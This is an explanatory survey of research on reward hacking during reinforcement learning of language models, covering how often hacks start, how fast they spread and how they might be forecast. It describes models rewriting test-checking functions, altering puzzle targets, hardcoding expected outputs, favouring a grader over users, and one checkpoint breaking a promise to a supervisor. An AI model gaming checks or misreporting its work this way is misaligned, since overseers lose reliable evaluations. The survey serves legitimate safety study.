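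Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Each training step used 256 rollouts, 16 per problem, so the first batch had about a 21% chance of containing such an answer, and the run was very likely to sample one within 20 steps. But hacking took about 80 to 100 steps to become common, so most of the delay came after the first such answer appeared. After 200 steps, the models from three runs hacked 79% of new problems on average. In another 14%, they solved the problem correctly but also replaced the tests.

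The growth rate from the forest stories doesn't carry over. At that rate of 0.17 per step, an exploit with a baseline rate of 0.09% would appear in half the answers after about 40 steps. The learning rate, the model and the number of rollouts all differed, and each can change the effect of a single update.

The problems also had to be hard enough. The researchers removed those that the starting model solved in all 16 attempts, leaving 992 that it solved about 20% of the time. An easier set didn't lead to hacking within a reasonable number of steps. This fits the "silver" result, since a model that often fails gains more from an exploit.

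Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. One person who reran the standard training reported almost no hacking. Another got the model to hack, but partly by training it on answers from a checkpoint that already hacked. Deng and colleagues used the same loophole with 992 LeetCode problems, and hacking came to dominate in Qwen3 models of two sizes, so the original result was not a fluke. A single failed run could be due to chance, a software difference or an unnoticed change in settings.

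### Many loopholes instead of one

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, reports much more trouble getting Qwen3 models to hack. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own faulty checker, and the problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. The researchers trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models still learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

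In one example run, the gap between the faulty checker's score and a secure checker's score grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstated the hacking, because some of it came from genuine but buggy solutions that passed weak tests.

The number of exploit types may explain much of the difference from the LeetCode environment, where every problem had the same loophole. If 256 rollouts cover 26 types equally, each type gets about 10. An exploit with a baseline rate of 0.09% on its own problems would then have less than a 1% chance of appearing in a batch. Each success would also do little to reinforce the other 25 types unless the model generalized from one to another. In Li and colleagues' tiny multiplication model, wrong answers similarly spread when every problem accepted the same wrong answer and faded when each problem accepted its own.

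EleutherAI tested generalization by fine-tuning models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, then testing them on problems with 13 other types. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, each succeeded about 35% of the time. When it didn't, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen3-32B fewer than 5%. A test of ability alone would have missed this difference. EleutherAI thinks Qwen3-32B's low rate of unprompted exploits may explain why it learned to hack so slowly, but this is a guess because EleutherAI had not yet reported reinforcement learning results for GPT-OSS-20B.

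### What earlier fine-tuning leaves behind

Models can also differ because of what they were trained on before reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to eight standard models on Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle in which a model can edit the program that checks its answer. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle.

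Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the six models on worked solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. It had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the filter kept every solution that passed the tests, including the cheats. These cheats were the 1.2% of examples that led to heavy hacking in two of the six models. When they removed the cheats and repeated the training with one of these two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

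The share of cheats in the training examples seemed to matter more than their number. With about 190 cheats in 15,600 examples, Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after reinforcement learning. With 100 cheats in 2,000 examples, it reached about 80%. These two sets also differ in total size, but Khalifa and colleagues ran a cleaner test with the size fixed at 2,000. In three small models, hacking began later when 5% of the examples were cheats than when 10% or 20% were, and in two of those models it also levelled off at a lower rate.

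Fine-tuning affected both which exploit the models used and how often they used one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen the cheats, nearly always rewrote the checking program so that it accepted anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which hadn't, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. A detector that looked only for edits to the checker would have missed all of the smaller model's hacks.

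Hacking was still near zero just after fine-tuning, so the risk is hard to detect by sampling. If 1,000 attempts contain no hack, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. In the forest stories, a word that started at roughly that rate became dominant in 45 steps.

### Features that come with good answers

In the examples so far, a program computed the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards from a language model that judges answers against a list of criteria. Their environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a second judge detects a planted feature, such as a particular word or praise for the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, with four features for each set.

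Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. Onset here is the first step at which the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature have both passed a threshold. That share can be as low as 15%, so these onset steps aren't comparable with those for the forest stories. The odds ratio, calculated from the first 60 steps of training, is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in a poor one.

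| Tasks | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Friendly closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Fixed three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
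| Following instructions | Friendly closing phrases | not reported | none |
| Health questions | Fixed format | not reported | none |

Features that were more common in poor answers took longer to spread, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between odds ratio and onset. A plausible explanation is that when a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces it along with their quality, but when it mostly appears in poor ones, the bonus has to outweigh their low scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features in the last two rows were too rare for the model to find in time.

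The correlation rests on six runs, and repeats with other bonuses weaken it, although Wang and colleagues write that it held. They repeated the test for two of the features with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both settings, the fixed format had a higher odds ratio than the particular words in the health answers but took much longer to spread. It took 316 steps against 133 with a bonus of 0.3, and 262 against 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

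The format was also harder to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. During training, the format took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. In the health answers, the particular words went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. A larger bonus made both features start spreading earlier, but it couldn't make up for the model's difficulty in writing the format.

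## Warning signs measured in the model before hacking is visible

When the baseline hack rate is one in a million, a thousand samples from the starting model will almost certainly contain no hacks. Several research groups have therefore looked for other measurements that change before the hack rate does. Most of these are informative only with checkpoints from the run, so they can warn of hacking during training but can't predict it beforehand.

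### Estimating how often a rare exploit occurs

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. EleutherAI assumed that when an exploit is very rare, such a model is most likely to reach it by first reasoning about it. Researchers can then write the opening of that reasoning, let the model continue, and use importance sampling to correct the result for the effect of the opening they wrote.

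Suppose a model starts its reasoning by mentioning a flaw in the checker once in a million attempts, and then exploits the flaw 20% of the time. Exploits that begin this way occur once in 5 million attempts, so researchers would need about 15 million ordinary rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing one. If they write the opening remark for the model, 100 rollouts will contain about 20 exploits. They can also calculate the probability that the model would write that remark itself, word by word, without sampling. Multiplying this probability by 20% gives the rate of one in 5 million.

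In practice the openings come from a second model, which writes many different ones. Each rollout that ends in an exploit counts with the weight

probability of the opening under the tested model ÷ its probability under the second model,

and every other rollout counts as zero. The average over all rollouts is the estimated exploit rate.

This estimate is correct on average if the second model can write every opening that the tested model can, but with a realistic number of rollouts it is usually too low. For example, the tested model might reach the exploit through a harmless-looking opening once in 1,000 attempts, while the second model writes such openings once in 100,000. A thousand rollouts would have only a 1% chance of including such an opening, and without one the estimate would miss nearly all the exploits.

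The second model therefore has to write openings that lead to exploits but still resemble the tested model's own reasoning. In EleutherAI's method, reasoning interpolation, the second model is a copy of the tested model fine-tuned on exploits with the reasoning left out. The copy learns to produce exploits but still reasons much as the original does, because its training examples contain no reasoning. Early in training, the tested model produced an exploit in 4.1% of attempts when its reasoning began with five words from the copy, and in 18.6% when it began with 100. With openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, it did so less than 1% of the time. The tested model was also about 400,000 times less likely, based on average log-probability, to write Claude's five-word openings than the copy's.

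EleutherAI tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B, using programming problems with many types of exploit. It fine-tuned the model on some types and tracked how often the model exploited problems of other types. It measured these rates on ordinary attempts with no supplied opening.

| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
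| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Up to step 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They were based on one to ten exploits with very unequal weights, which is also how later estimates can exceed 100%. At the rate estimated for step 1, a run of 12,800 rollouts would look safe, but at the measured rate it would contain about four exploits.

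The assumption about reasoning was part of the problem. The supplied openings lead to deliberate exploits, but most early exploits looked accidental. At step 15, the reasoning for 62.5% of the exploits in ordinary attempts contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By step 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%.

### A trend that separated 16 cases

Even if the estimates are far too low, a rise in them may still be informative. EleutherAI tried to predict whether the model would ever use a given type of exploit in more than 10% of its attempts. For each type, it fitted a line to the early estimates against the logarithm of the training step and used the slope as a risk score. Six of the 16 cases passed 10%. The score's AUC was 0.90 with the first two checkpoints and 1.00 with the first three, when the measured exploit rate was still below 1%. With three checkpoints, openings from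 a fine-tuned model of another family gave an AUC of 0.82, and Claude's openings gave 0.52.

The perfect score is less impressive because eight of the ten negative cases came from comparison models that EleutherAI had trained on other material and that never learned to exploit. As EleutherAI acknowledges, telling a model trained on exploits from one that wasn't is much easier than telling which of two similar runs will hack. Within the model trained on exploits, six types passed 10% and two did not. Those two were ranked lowest, which is encouraging, but a random ordering would do the same one time in 28.

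EleutherAI also used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, because it was cheaper and its learning curve was more predictable. Fine-tuning gives the model examples of exploits at every step. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to find an exploit in its own rollouts, so the estimates might stay flat until shortly before hacking rises sharply.

A developer could calculate the estimate for an untrained model, but the method failed when it relied on a single early estimate. Calculating the slope requires at least two checkpoints. The method also needs example exploits to train the copy, so it covers unknown loopholes only if they resemble known ones.

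### Predicting what the proxy will accept

A model can stumble on an exploit without knowing anything about how its answers are scored. To exploit a scoring program deliberately, it needs some idea of what the program will let through. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked how this knowledge develops during reinforcement learning. They call it PRIME, after the paper's title, and divide it into three abilities:

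- judging whether a solution is correct
- predicting whether the proxy will accept it
- explaining how a wrong solution could be accepted.

In their main experiments, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on programming problems. The tests had three loopholes, one of which let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything. To measure PRIME, they showed every checkpoint the same tasks and candidate solutions, without any test results, and asked it one question for each of three abilities. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. A checkpoint's PRIME score is the share of known hacks on which its answers got at least 4 for all three abilities.

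The model could judge correctness well enough to pass the researchers' threshold at about step 27, predict acceptance at step 47 and explain exploits at step 103. Sustained hacking, which the researchers define as a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164. (Deng and colleagues use 50%.) The model's written reasoning during training lacked about a third of the knowledge of exploits that the questions revealed.

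The PRIME score also gave a rough forecast of when sustained hacking would start:

| Current PRIME score | Steps until sustained hacking |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | more than 60 |
| 0.35 | about 40 |
| 0.55 | about 20 |

A score that rises during training will correlate with hacking if hacking rises too. To account for this, Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before the onset of hacking and compared those with similar current hack rates. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, the average hack rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with low PRIME scores, 18% for those with middle scores and 37% for those with high scores. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%. The score therefore contained information about the timing and severity of hacking that the current hack rate did not.

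### What a high PRIME score means

The forecast works only while the reward stays faulty. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copy on the true reward. The copy's hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. According to the table, a model with that score should soon hack heavily.

When they restored the faulty reward after 80 steps, the hack rate returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. A developer who sampled this model before the second round of faulty training would have seen a 3% hack rate and might have expected hacking to return slowly. The PRIME score was a better warning, so it may be useful before a run whose starting model has already been trained with reinforcement learning on a similar reward. However, this is a single case, and a baseline hack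 rate of 3% is already high.

The score is much less informative for an ordinary starting model. Beigi and colleagues put the honest baseline at about 0.15, and at that score they forecast only that sustained hacking is more than 60 steps away. The number of steps would presumably change with the learning rate and other settings. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, and all the forecasts come from coding tasks with known loopholes.

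They also looked for the three abilities in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The signals appeared at about steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly before the answers to the questions changed. Removing them lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected coding accuracy, which suggests that the model uses these abilities when it hacks. But they found the signals using a checkpoint from step 200, after hacking had become common. A developer watching a first run wouldn't yet have that checkpoint.

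### The Price equation

A rising PRIME score doesn't show why training raised it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an exact expression for how much one update changes any measurable trait. The expression is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average value in a population.

Let P(y) be the probability of a prompt and output y before an update, and P′(y) the probability afterwards. Let s(y) measure the trait, for example 1 if the output contains an exploit and 0 if it doesn't. The average level of the trait before the update is

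T = Σ P(y)s(y).

Define the reinforcement of an output as

ω(y) = P′(y)/P(y).

An output with ω = 2 became twice as likely. Because P′(y) = P(y)ω(y) and the new probabilities add up to one, the average of ω under the old probabilities is 1. The change in the trait is therefore

ΔT = Σ P(y)ω(y)s(y) − Σ P(y)s(y)

= average of ωs − (average of ω) × (average of s)

= Cov(ω, s).

The last line is the definition of covariance, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait get more reinforcement. Suppose 10% of outputs contain an exploit, and an update makes those outputs 1.5 times as likely on average. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.05, so the hack rate rises to 15%.

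The equation gains a second term, the average of ω × Δs, if the score of a fixed output can change, as it can for a trait measured in the model's activations. This term is zero for a trait that depends only on the text.

The derivation also holds when the reward does not target the trait. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones contain flattery. If an update makes correct answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong ones 0.8 times as likely, flattery rises from 20% to 22% of answers, even though the reward did not target it. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking".

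### Learning to follow a hint

They tested the equation on sycophancy, meaning a tendency to adopt an answer because someone suggested it. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four options. Except in a control group, each prompt included another person's suggestion of one of the options. The suggestion was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

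To test for sycophancy, the researchers gave the model 512 questions, each with two different wrong suggestions. They measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested the other wrong answer.

When suggestions were correct 10% or 25% of the time, sycophancy ended near zero, as it did in the control group. The model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in one of the three runs at 50%, two of the three at 75%, and two of the three at 90%. After averaging over the three runs, the sum of the covariances from each update was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition.

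Sycophancy took over only at some levels of suggestion accuracy, which is known before training. Even at those levels, accuracy didn't determine how a single run would end, since runs with the same accuracy ended very differently. The control runs reached 99% accuracy on questions without suggestions, so the model could learn the arithmetic. Always following suggestions that were 75% accurate would have given correct answers only about 75% of the time, so the runs that became sycophantic had apparently settled on an easier habit that earned less reward. This shows that a shortcut can take over in one run and not in another with identical settings, though it isn't strictly reward hacking, because the reward was accurate.

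### From one update to a whole run

The equation closely matches the measurements, but it did not forecast them, because calculating ω requires the model's probabilities both before and after an update. Soubki and colleagues sampled outputs from one checkpoint and calculated how likely the next checkpoint was to produce the same outputs. Once the next checkpoint existed, anyone could have measured the new level of the trait by sampling from it. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes rather than forecast them.

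To forecast many updates ahead, a developer has to assume how reinforcement will behave in them. The logistic growth model assumes a constant growth factor, and the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty assumes that ω stays fixed for the whole run. The Price equation holds under any assumption, so it can't be used to tell which one is correct.

A second experiment, by Soubki and colleagues, tracked 15 features of a 2-billion-parameter model's activations during 20 updates of training on school mathematics. They chose the features before training by how strongly each correlated with reward. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active during training, and those with a negative correlation became less active. The changes levelled off after three to five updates, even though the model kept getting better at the problems. The initial correlation predicted the direction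 of change fairly well but was poor at predicting its size. It also can't be measured for an exploit that never appears in the samples.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to work out when training will favour reasoning about the reward over behaviour that scores well without it. In this model, more varied training tasks can make up for a lower starting probability of reasoning about the reward. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires the variety of tasks to grow by about the same factor each time. A developer would still have to find out whether real runs follow that line, and where it lies.

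*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Like the Price equation, it addresses why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, but it aims to identify the training pressures responsible. A covariance alone doesn't identify them. The covariance of 0.02 in the flattery example could have been the same if the scoring program had rewarded flattery directly. A developer would then need to fix the reward, which might not be necessary in the original example.

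Apollo Research tested the framework on several training pipelines and models. It proposes using the measurements to compare explanations of how traits spread and to design interventions that address the cause. Like the Price equation, the framework is a tool for analysing training as it happens, and would need further assumptions to make a forecast from the untrained model.

### Sensitivity to what the grader rewards

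Besides particular exploits, a model may learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. OpenAI calls this reward-seeking and notes that a model might seek a high score for its own sake or to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification. If the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do the task well, so its hack rate can be zero.

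Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two possibilities by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, using a different set for each copy. In the first copy's set, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. The second copy's set reverses these preferences. For example, if the first copy then uses the first style 90% of the time and the second copy uses it 10% of the time, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favour.

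The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preference and another party's. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models treated it as evidence of the others' preferences, so a model acting on users' preferences could look like one acting on the grader's.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The increase was clear in two of the four main tests, and results were mixed in the other two. When the documents set two of the parties other than the grader against each other, the gap changed comparatively little during training.

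They also tested honesty. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish the work only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

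In each set of documents, OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences. When the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one, so testing only under those conditions would have made it look as if training had improved the model's honesty.

The method also picked out models that had learned to hack. Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks until they edited the test files. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the hacking version and 2 for the original. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap could be an early warning during training. These results don't establish that the rise would come early enough to be useful, because both models were already hacking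 when the researchers measured them.

### The attempt to repeat it in Olmo 3

The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking over time comes from a single o3 run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not reproduce this increase in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

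This counts against the idea that such training always makes models more reward-seeking, but it doesn't overturn the o3 result. The models and their training differ, and a longer or more varied run might have had a different effect. The measurement is also hard to get right. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and fine-tuning procedure extensively before the results were reliable, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. The models also sometimes fail to recall the invented preferences during a task, so they can't act on them.

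Developers can apply the method before a run starts, and the 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b shows that a model may already favour the grader at that stage. Højmark and colleagues didn't test whether a larger starting gap leads to earlier or more frequent hacking. To see whether the gap is growing, a developer has to test checkpoints from the run, and each test takes a lot of compute. The coding-style measurements on o3 required 36 separately fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

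## Forecasting hacking onset from smaller pilot runs

Sampling the starting model gives a developer the baseline hack rate, but not how fast training will amplify it. Developers can estimate that speed from pilot runs. SimHack (Deng et al., October 2026) uses pilot runs of a small model to learn how each batch of answers changes the model's later behaviour. It then simulates runs of a larger model under other settings and forecasts when hacks will make up half of the rollouts. The paper is the most direct published test of whether a run's settings can predict reward hacking before the run starts.

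### 325 runs with two loopholes

Deng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard LeetCode problems. An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed either the real tests or a weaker check.

In 305 of the runs, the weaker check was the run_tests() loophole from the earlier LeetCode environment, in which the model can define the function that checks its own solution. In the other 20, the prompt asked for minimalist code that should pass the examples shown, and the weaker check ran only those examples, so the model could pass by hardcoding the expected outputs.

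A program labelled every answer as correct, a hack or other, using tests hidden from the model. For the first loophole, it also examined any run_tests() function the model had written. If that function accepted a placeholder solution, such as one that always returned 0, the answer counted as a hack even when its own solution worked. For the second loophole, an answer counted as a hack only if it passed every example and failed every other test.

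The 325 runs cover 33 recipes and about 75,000 training steps, and took about 9,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. Most recipes have several runs that differ only by chance, so Deng and colleagues could measure how much the onset varies within a recipe.

### One baseline rate, many onsets

Prime Intellect kept the recipe fixed and changed the baseline rate by rewarding different words, and rarer words generally took longer to spread. SimHack's main test varies the recipe instead. Its eight target recipes all start from the same 4-billion-parameter model and use the same tasks, so they share one baseline hack rate, and a forecast based only on that rate would give all eight the same onset. Their actual onsets differed substantially, and so did the onsets of repeated runs of a single recipe.

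Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a reason for this. They divide answers into hacks, correct answers and rejected answers. For each group there is a direction in which changing the model's weights raises the log of the group's probability fastest; call these h, g and n. Let p be the share of answers that the scoring program accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The log of the ratio of hacks to correct answers then changes at the rate

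p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|²].

The second term in the brackets is never negative and grows with the share of hacks. The first term can have either sign, and is positive when the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers.

Suppose 1% of accepted answers are hacks and |h − g|² is 1, so the second term is 0.01. If the first term is 0.05, hacks become more common relative to correct answers. If it is −0.05, they become less common, even though the starting share of hacks is the same. The derivation assumes infinitely small updates, no sampling noise, and a scoring program that never rejects a correct answer. Even so, it shows that the baseline rate leaves out how training on one kind of answer affects the others.

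The runs with visible examples had a similar problem. Among the answers that passed only the examples, programs with hard-coded outputs were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs, but they eventually became the more common kind.

### Learning what each batch does

SimHack adapts a method that Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, developed to predict a language model's loss, a measure of its error, on a test example during fine-tuning. They assume that each training step multiplies the loss by one number and adds another:

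new loss = α × old loss + β,

where α and β depend on the examples in that step's batch. Using both numbers lets the order of training matter. If one batch halves a loss of 100 and the next subtracts 20, the loss ends at 30. In the reverse order, it ends at 40.

Fitting the model requires at least two training steps for every training example, and Guu and colleagues found that 20 to 60 were more than enough. SimHack has far less data, since ten pilot runs of average length contain about 2,400 steps, or 2.4 for each of the 992 tasks. It also has more effects to estimate, because a hack on one task might affect both hacking and correct answers on every other task. Fitting separate multipliers and additions for all these combinations would require nearly 8 million parameters.

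Deng and colleagues avoid this by giving each task short lists of numbers for its correct answers and for its hacks. Some lists describe how the task influences other tasks, and some describe how it responds to their influence. The effect of one task on another is the dot product of the first task's influence list and the second task's response list. Tasks with similar lists therefore have similar effects, even if the pilot runs never put them in the same batch.

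### One simulated update

Take a task that the starting model solves in 20% of rollouts, hacks in 0.1% and fails in the remaining 79.9%. SimHack stores the first two rates as log-odds against failure:

ln(0.2/0.799) = −1.39 for solving

ln(0.001/0.799) = −6.68 for hacking.

These two numbers stay fixed, and training adds an offset, Δ, to each, starting at zero. To get the current rates, the simulator multiplies the starting rates for solving and hacking by e^Δ, using each one's own offset, then rescales all three rates to add up to one.

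At the start of each update, the simulator takes the next 16 tasks in the recipe's order and draws 16 outcomes for each task from that task's current rates. Each outcome is only a label ("correct", "hack" or "other"), and no language model writes any code at this point.

The simulator then weights the outcomes as GRPO would. Suppose one task gets three correct answers, one hack and twelve answers that compile but fail. The correct answers and the hack earn 3.5 points each and the others earn 0.5, so each correct answer and the hack get a weight of +1.73. The simulator multiplies these weights by the sender lists for the correct answers and hacks, then averages the results within each task and across the batch.

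Combining that average with a task's receiver lists gives a multiplier A and an addition b for each of its offsets. Leaving out a smoothing step that spreads each change over several updates, the new offset is

Δ + ρ(AΔ + b),

where ρ adjusts for the learning rate. Suppose a task's hacking offset is 2, A is 0.05, b is 0.1 and ρ is 1. The offset rises by 0.05 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.2, to 2.2. If the offset for solving stays at 0.5, the hack rate on this task rises from 0.65% to 0.79%. The same batch changes the rates for all 992 tasks, including those not in it.

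The A term makes the odds of hacking grow faster as hacking becomes more common. If the values in this example applied at every step and hacking started with no offset, hacks would make up half of the task's answers after 31 steps. With A at zero, this would take 71 steps, and the formula would reduce to the earlier logistic model, in which the odds of hacking grow by a constant factor at each step.

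### A range of onsets

Deng and colleagues fit the lists by replaying the pilot runs through the simulator with the small model's actual answers. They adjust the numbers until the simulated rates match the shares of correct, hacked and other answers at each step as closely as possible, then keep the numbers fixed.

For a new run, they sample the larger starting model 1,024 times on each task to get its starting rates. The recipe's task order determines which tasks enter each simulated batch, and its number of rollouts determines how many outcomes the simulator draws. The learning rate scales the updates, so a run at 0.00003 gets updates 43% as large as one at 0.00007. The simulator uses no information about the larger model except its starting rates, so SimHack assumes that a hack on one task affects the other tasks in roughly the same way in the larger model as in the smaller one.

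Simulated runs of the same recipe differ because their outcomes are drawn at random, so Deng and colleagues simulate each recipe 100 times and use the range of onset steps as the forecast. If the median simulated onset is step 90 but a fifth of the runs reach onset by step 70, a developer who plans to stop at step 70 has about a one-in-five chance that hacking will already dominate.

### Eight recipes for a larger model

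In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same random task order. They then forecast hacking onset for eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. Each recipe had ten real runs that they had not used to fit the simulator.

For comparison, they split the ten real runs of each recipe at random into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to forecast the other's. They scored SimHack against the same held-out groups and averaged the results over 100 splits.

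They also scored forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs reach onset, using a loss that is four times as large for a late forecast as for an equally early one. A forecast that is 20% too late has a loss of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for one that is 20% too early.

| Target recipe | Median error, SimHack | Median error, five real runs | Early-onset loss, SimHack | Early-onset loss, five real runs |
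|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Same task order as the pilot runs | 13.8% | 27.9% | 0.156 | 0.105 |
| Another random order | 13.3% | 16.9% | 0.062 | 0.113 |
| Most-hacked tasks first | 7.9% | 27.4% | 0.060 | 0.067 |
| Most-hacked tasks last | 18.1% | 44.5% | 0.149 | 0.276 |
| Easiest tasks first | 9.5% | 8.8% | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| 32 rollouts per task | 19.3% | 40.3% | 0.144 | 0.038 |
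| 64 rollouts per task | 8.5% | 22.3% | 0.023 | 0.037 |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% | 0.079 | 0.083 |

On average, SimHack's forecast of the median had less than half the error of the forecast from five real runs. It also ranked the recipes more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67. A random ordering of eight recipes would reach 0.85 less than 1% of the time.

The comparison makes real runs look somewhat worse than they are, because the 23.5% figure combines the chance variation of both groups of five. Five real runs are probably closer than that to a recipe's typical onset. The median of all ten runs always lies between the two groups' medians, so a forecaster who knew it would have, on average, exactly half the error, measured in steps, of one who knew only five of the runs. SimHack's error was 48% of the five-run error, so it did about as well as this better-informed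 forecaster.

For early onsets, which matter more to a developer deciding when to stop, SimHack had almost no advantage. Its slightly lower average loss comes entirely from the recipe that puts the most-hacked tasks last. Over the other seven recipes, the five real runs had a lower average loss than SimHack (0.055 against 0.069).

### The recipe with no error

Both methods have an error of exactly zero on the recipe with the lower learning rate, probably because none of the ten real runs reached onset. Deng and colleagues assign the final training step as the onset of any run that never reaches it, so all ten runs would have the same value, and a simulator that also produced no onset would match them exactly. They don't state that this happened, but ten runs subject to chance would otherwise be unlikely to produce zero error in every split, including in the early-onset loss.

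If so, the forecast for this recipe was inaccurate about timing but still useful, because a developer could correctly conclude from it that the run would finish before hacking took over. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs. If both methods ranked it last, the rank correlations for the remaining seven recipes are about 0.78 and 0.50.

### Rollouts, learning rate and task order

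In the real runs, more rollouts per task could make hacking start earlier, and the lower learning rate apparently delayed it beyond the end of training. Both results agree with the simple arithmetic of sampling and update size, but the simulator also estimates how large the shift will be.

Task order is harder to reason about. Many developers train on easy problems first, and in these runs that order led to earlier hacking than many alternatives. The results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) at first seem to show the opposite. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same loophole with the same default settings, ten times on a set of hard problems and ten times on a set of easy ones. The starting model solved about 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set. All ten runs on the hard set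 led to hacking, compared with six of the ten on the easy set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average.

The results are compatible because an easy-first order keeps all the hard problems but puts them last, while the easy set replaces many of them. Wong and colleagues recommend either easier problems or curriculum learning (arranging the tasks in a deliberate order). Their experiment supports only using easier problems, and the easy-first runs are a reason to be careful with curriculum learning.

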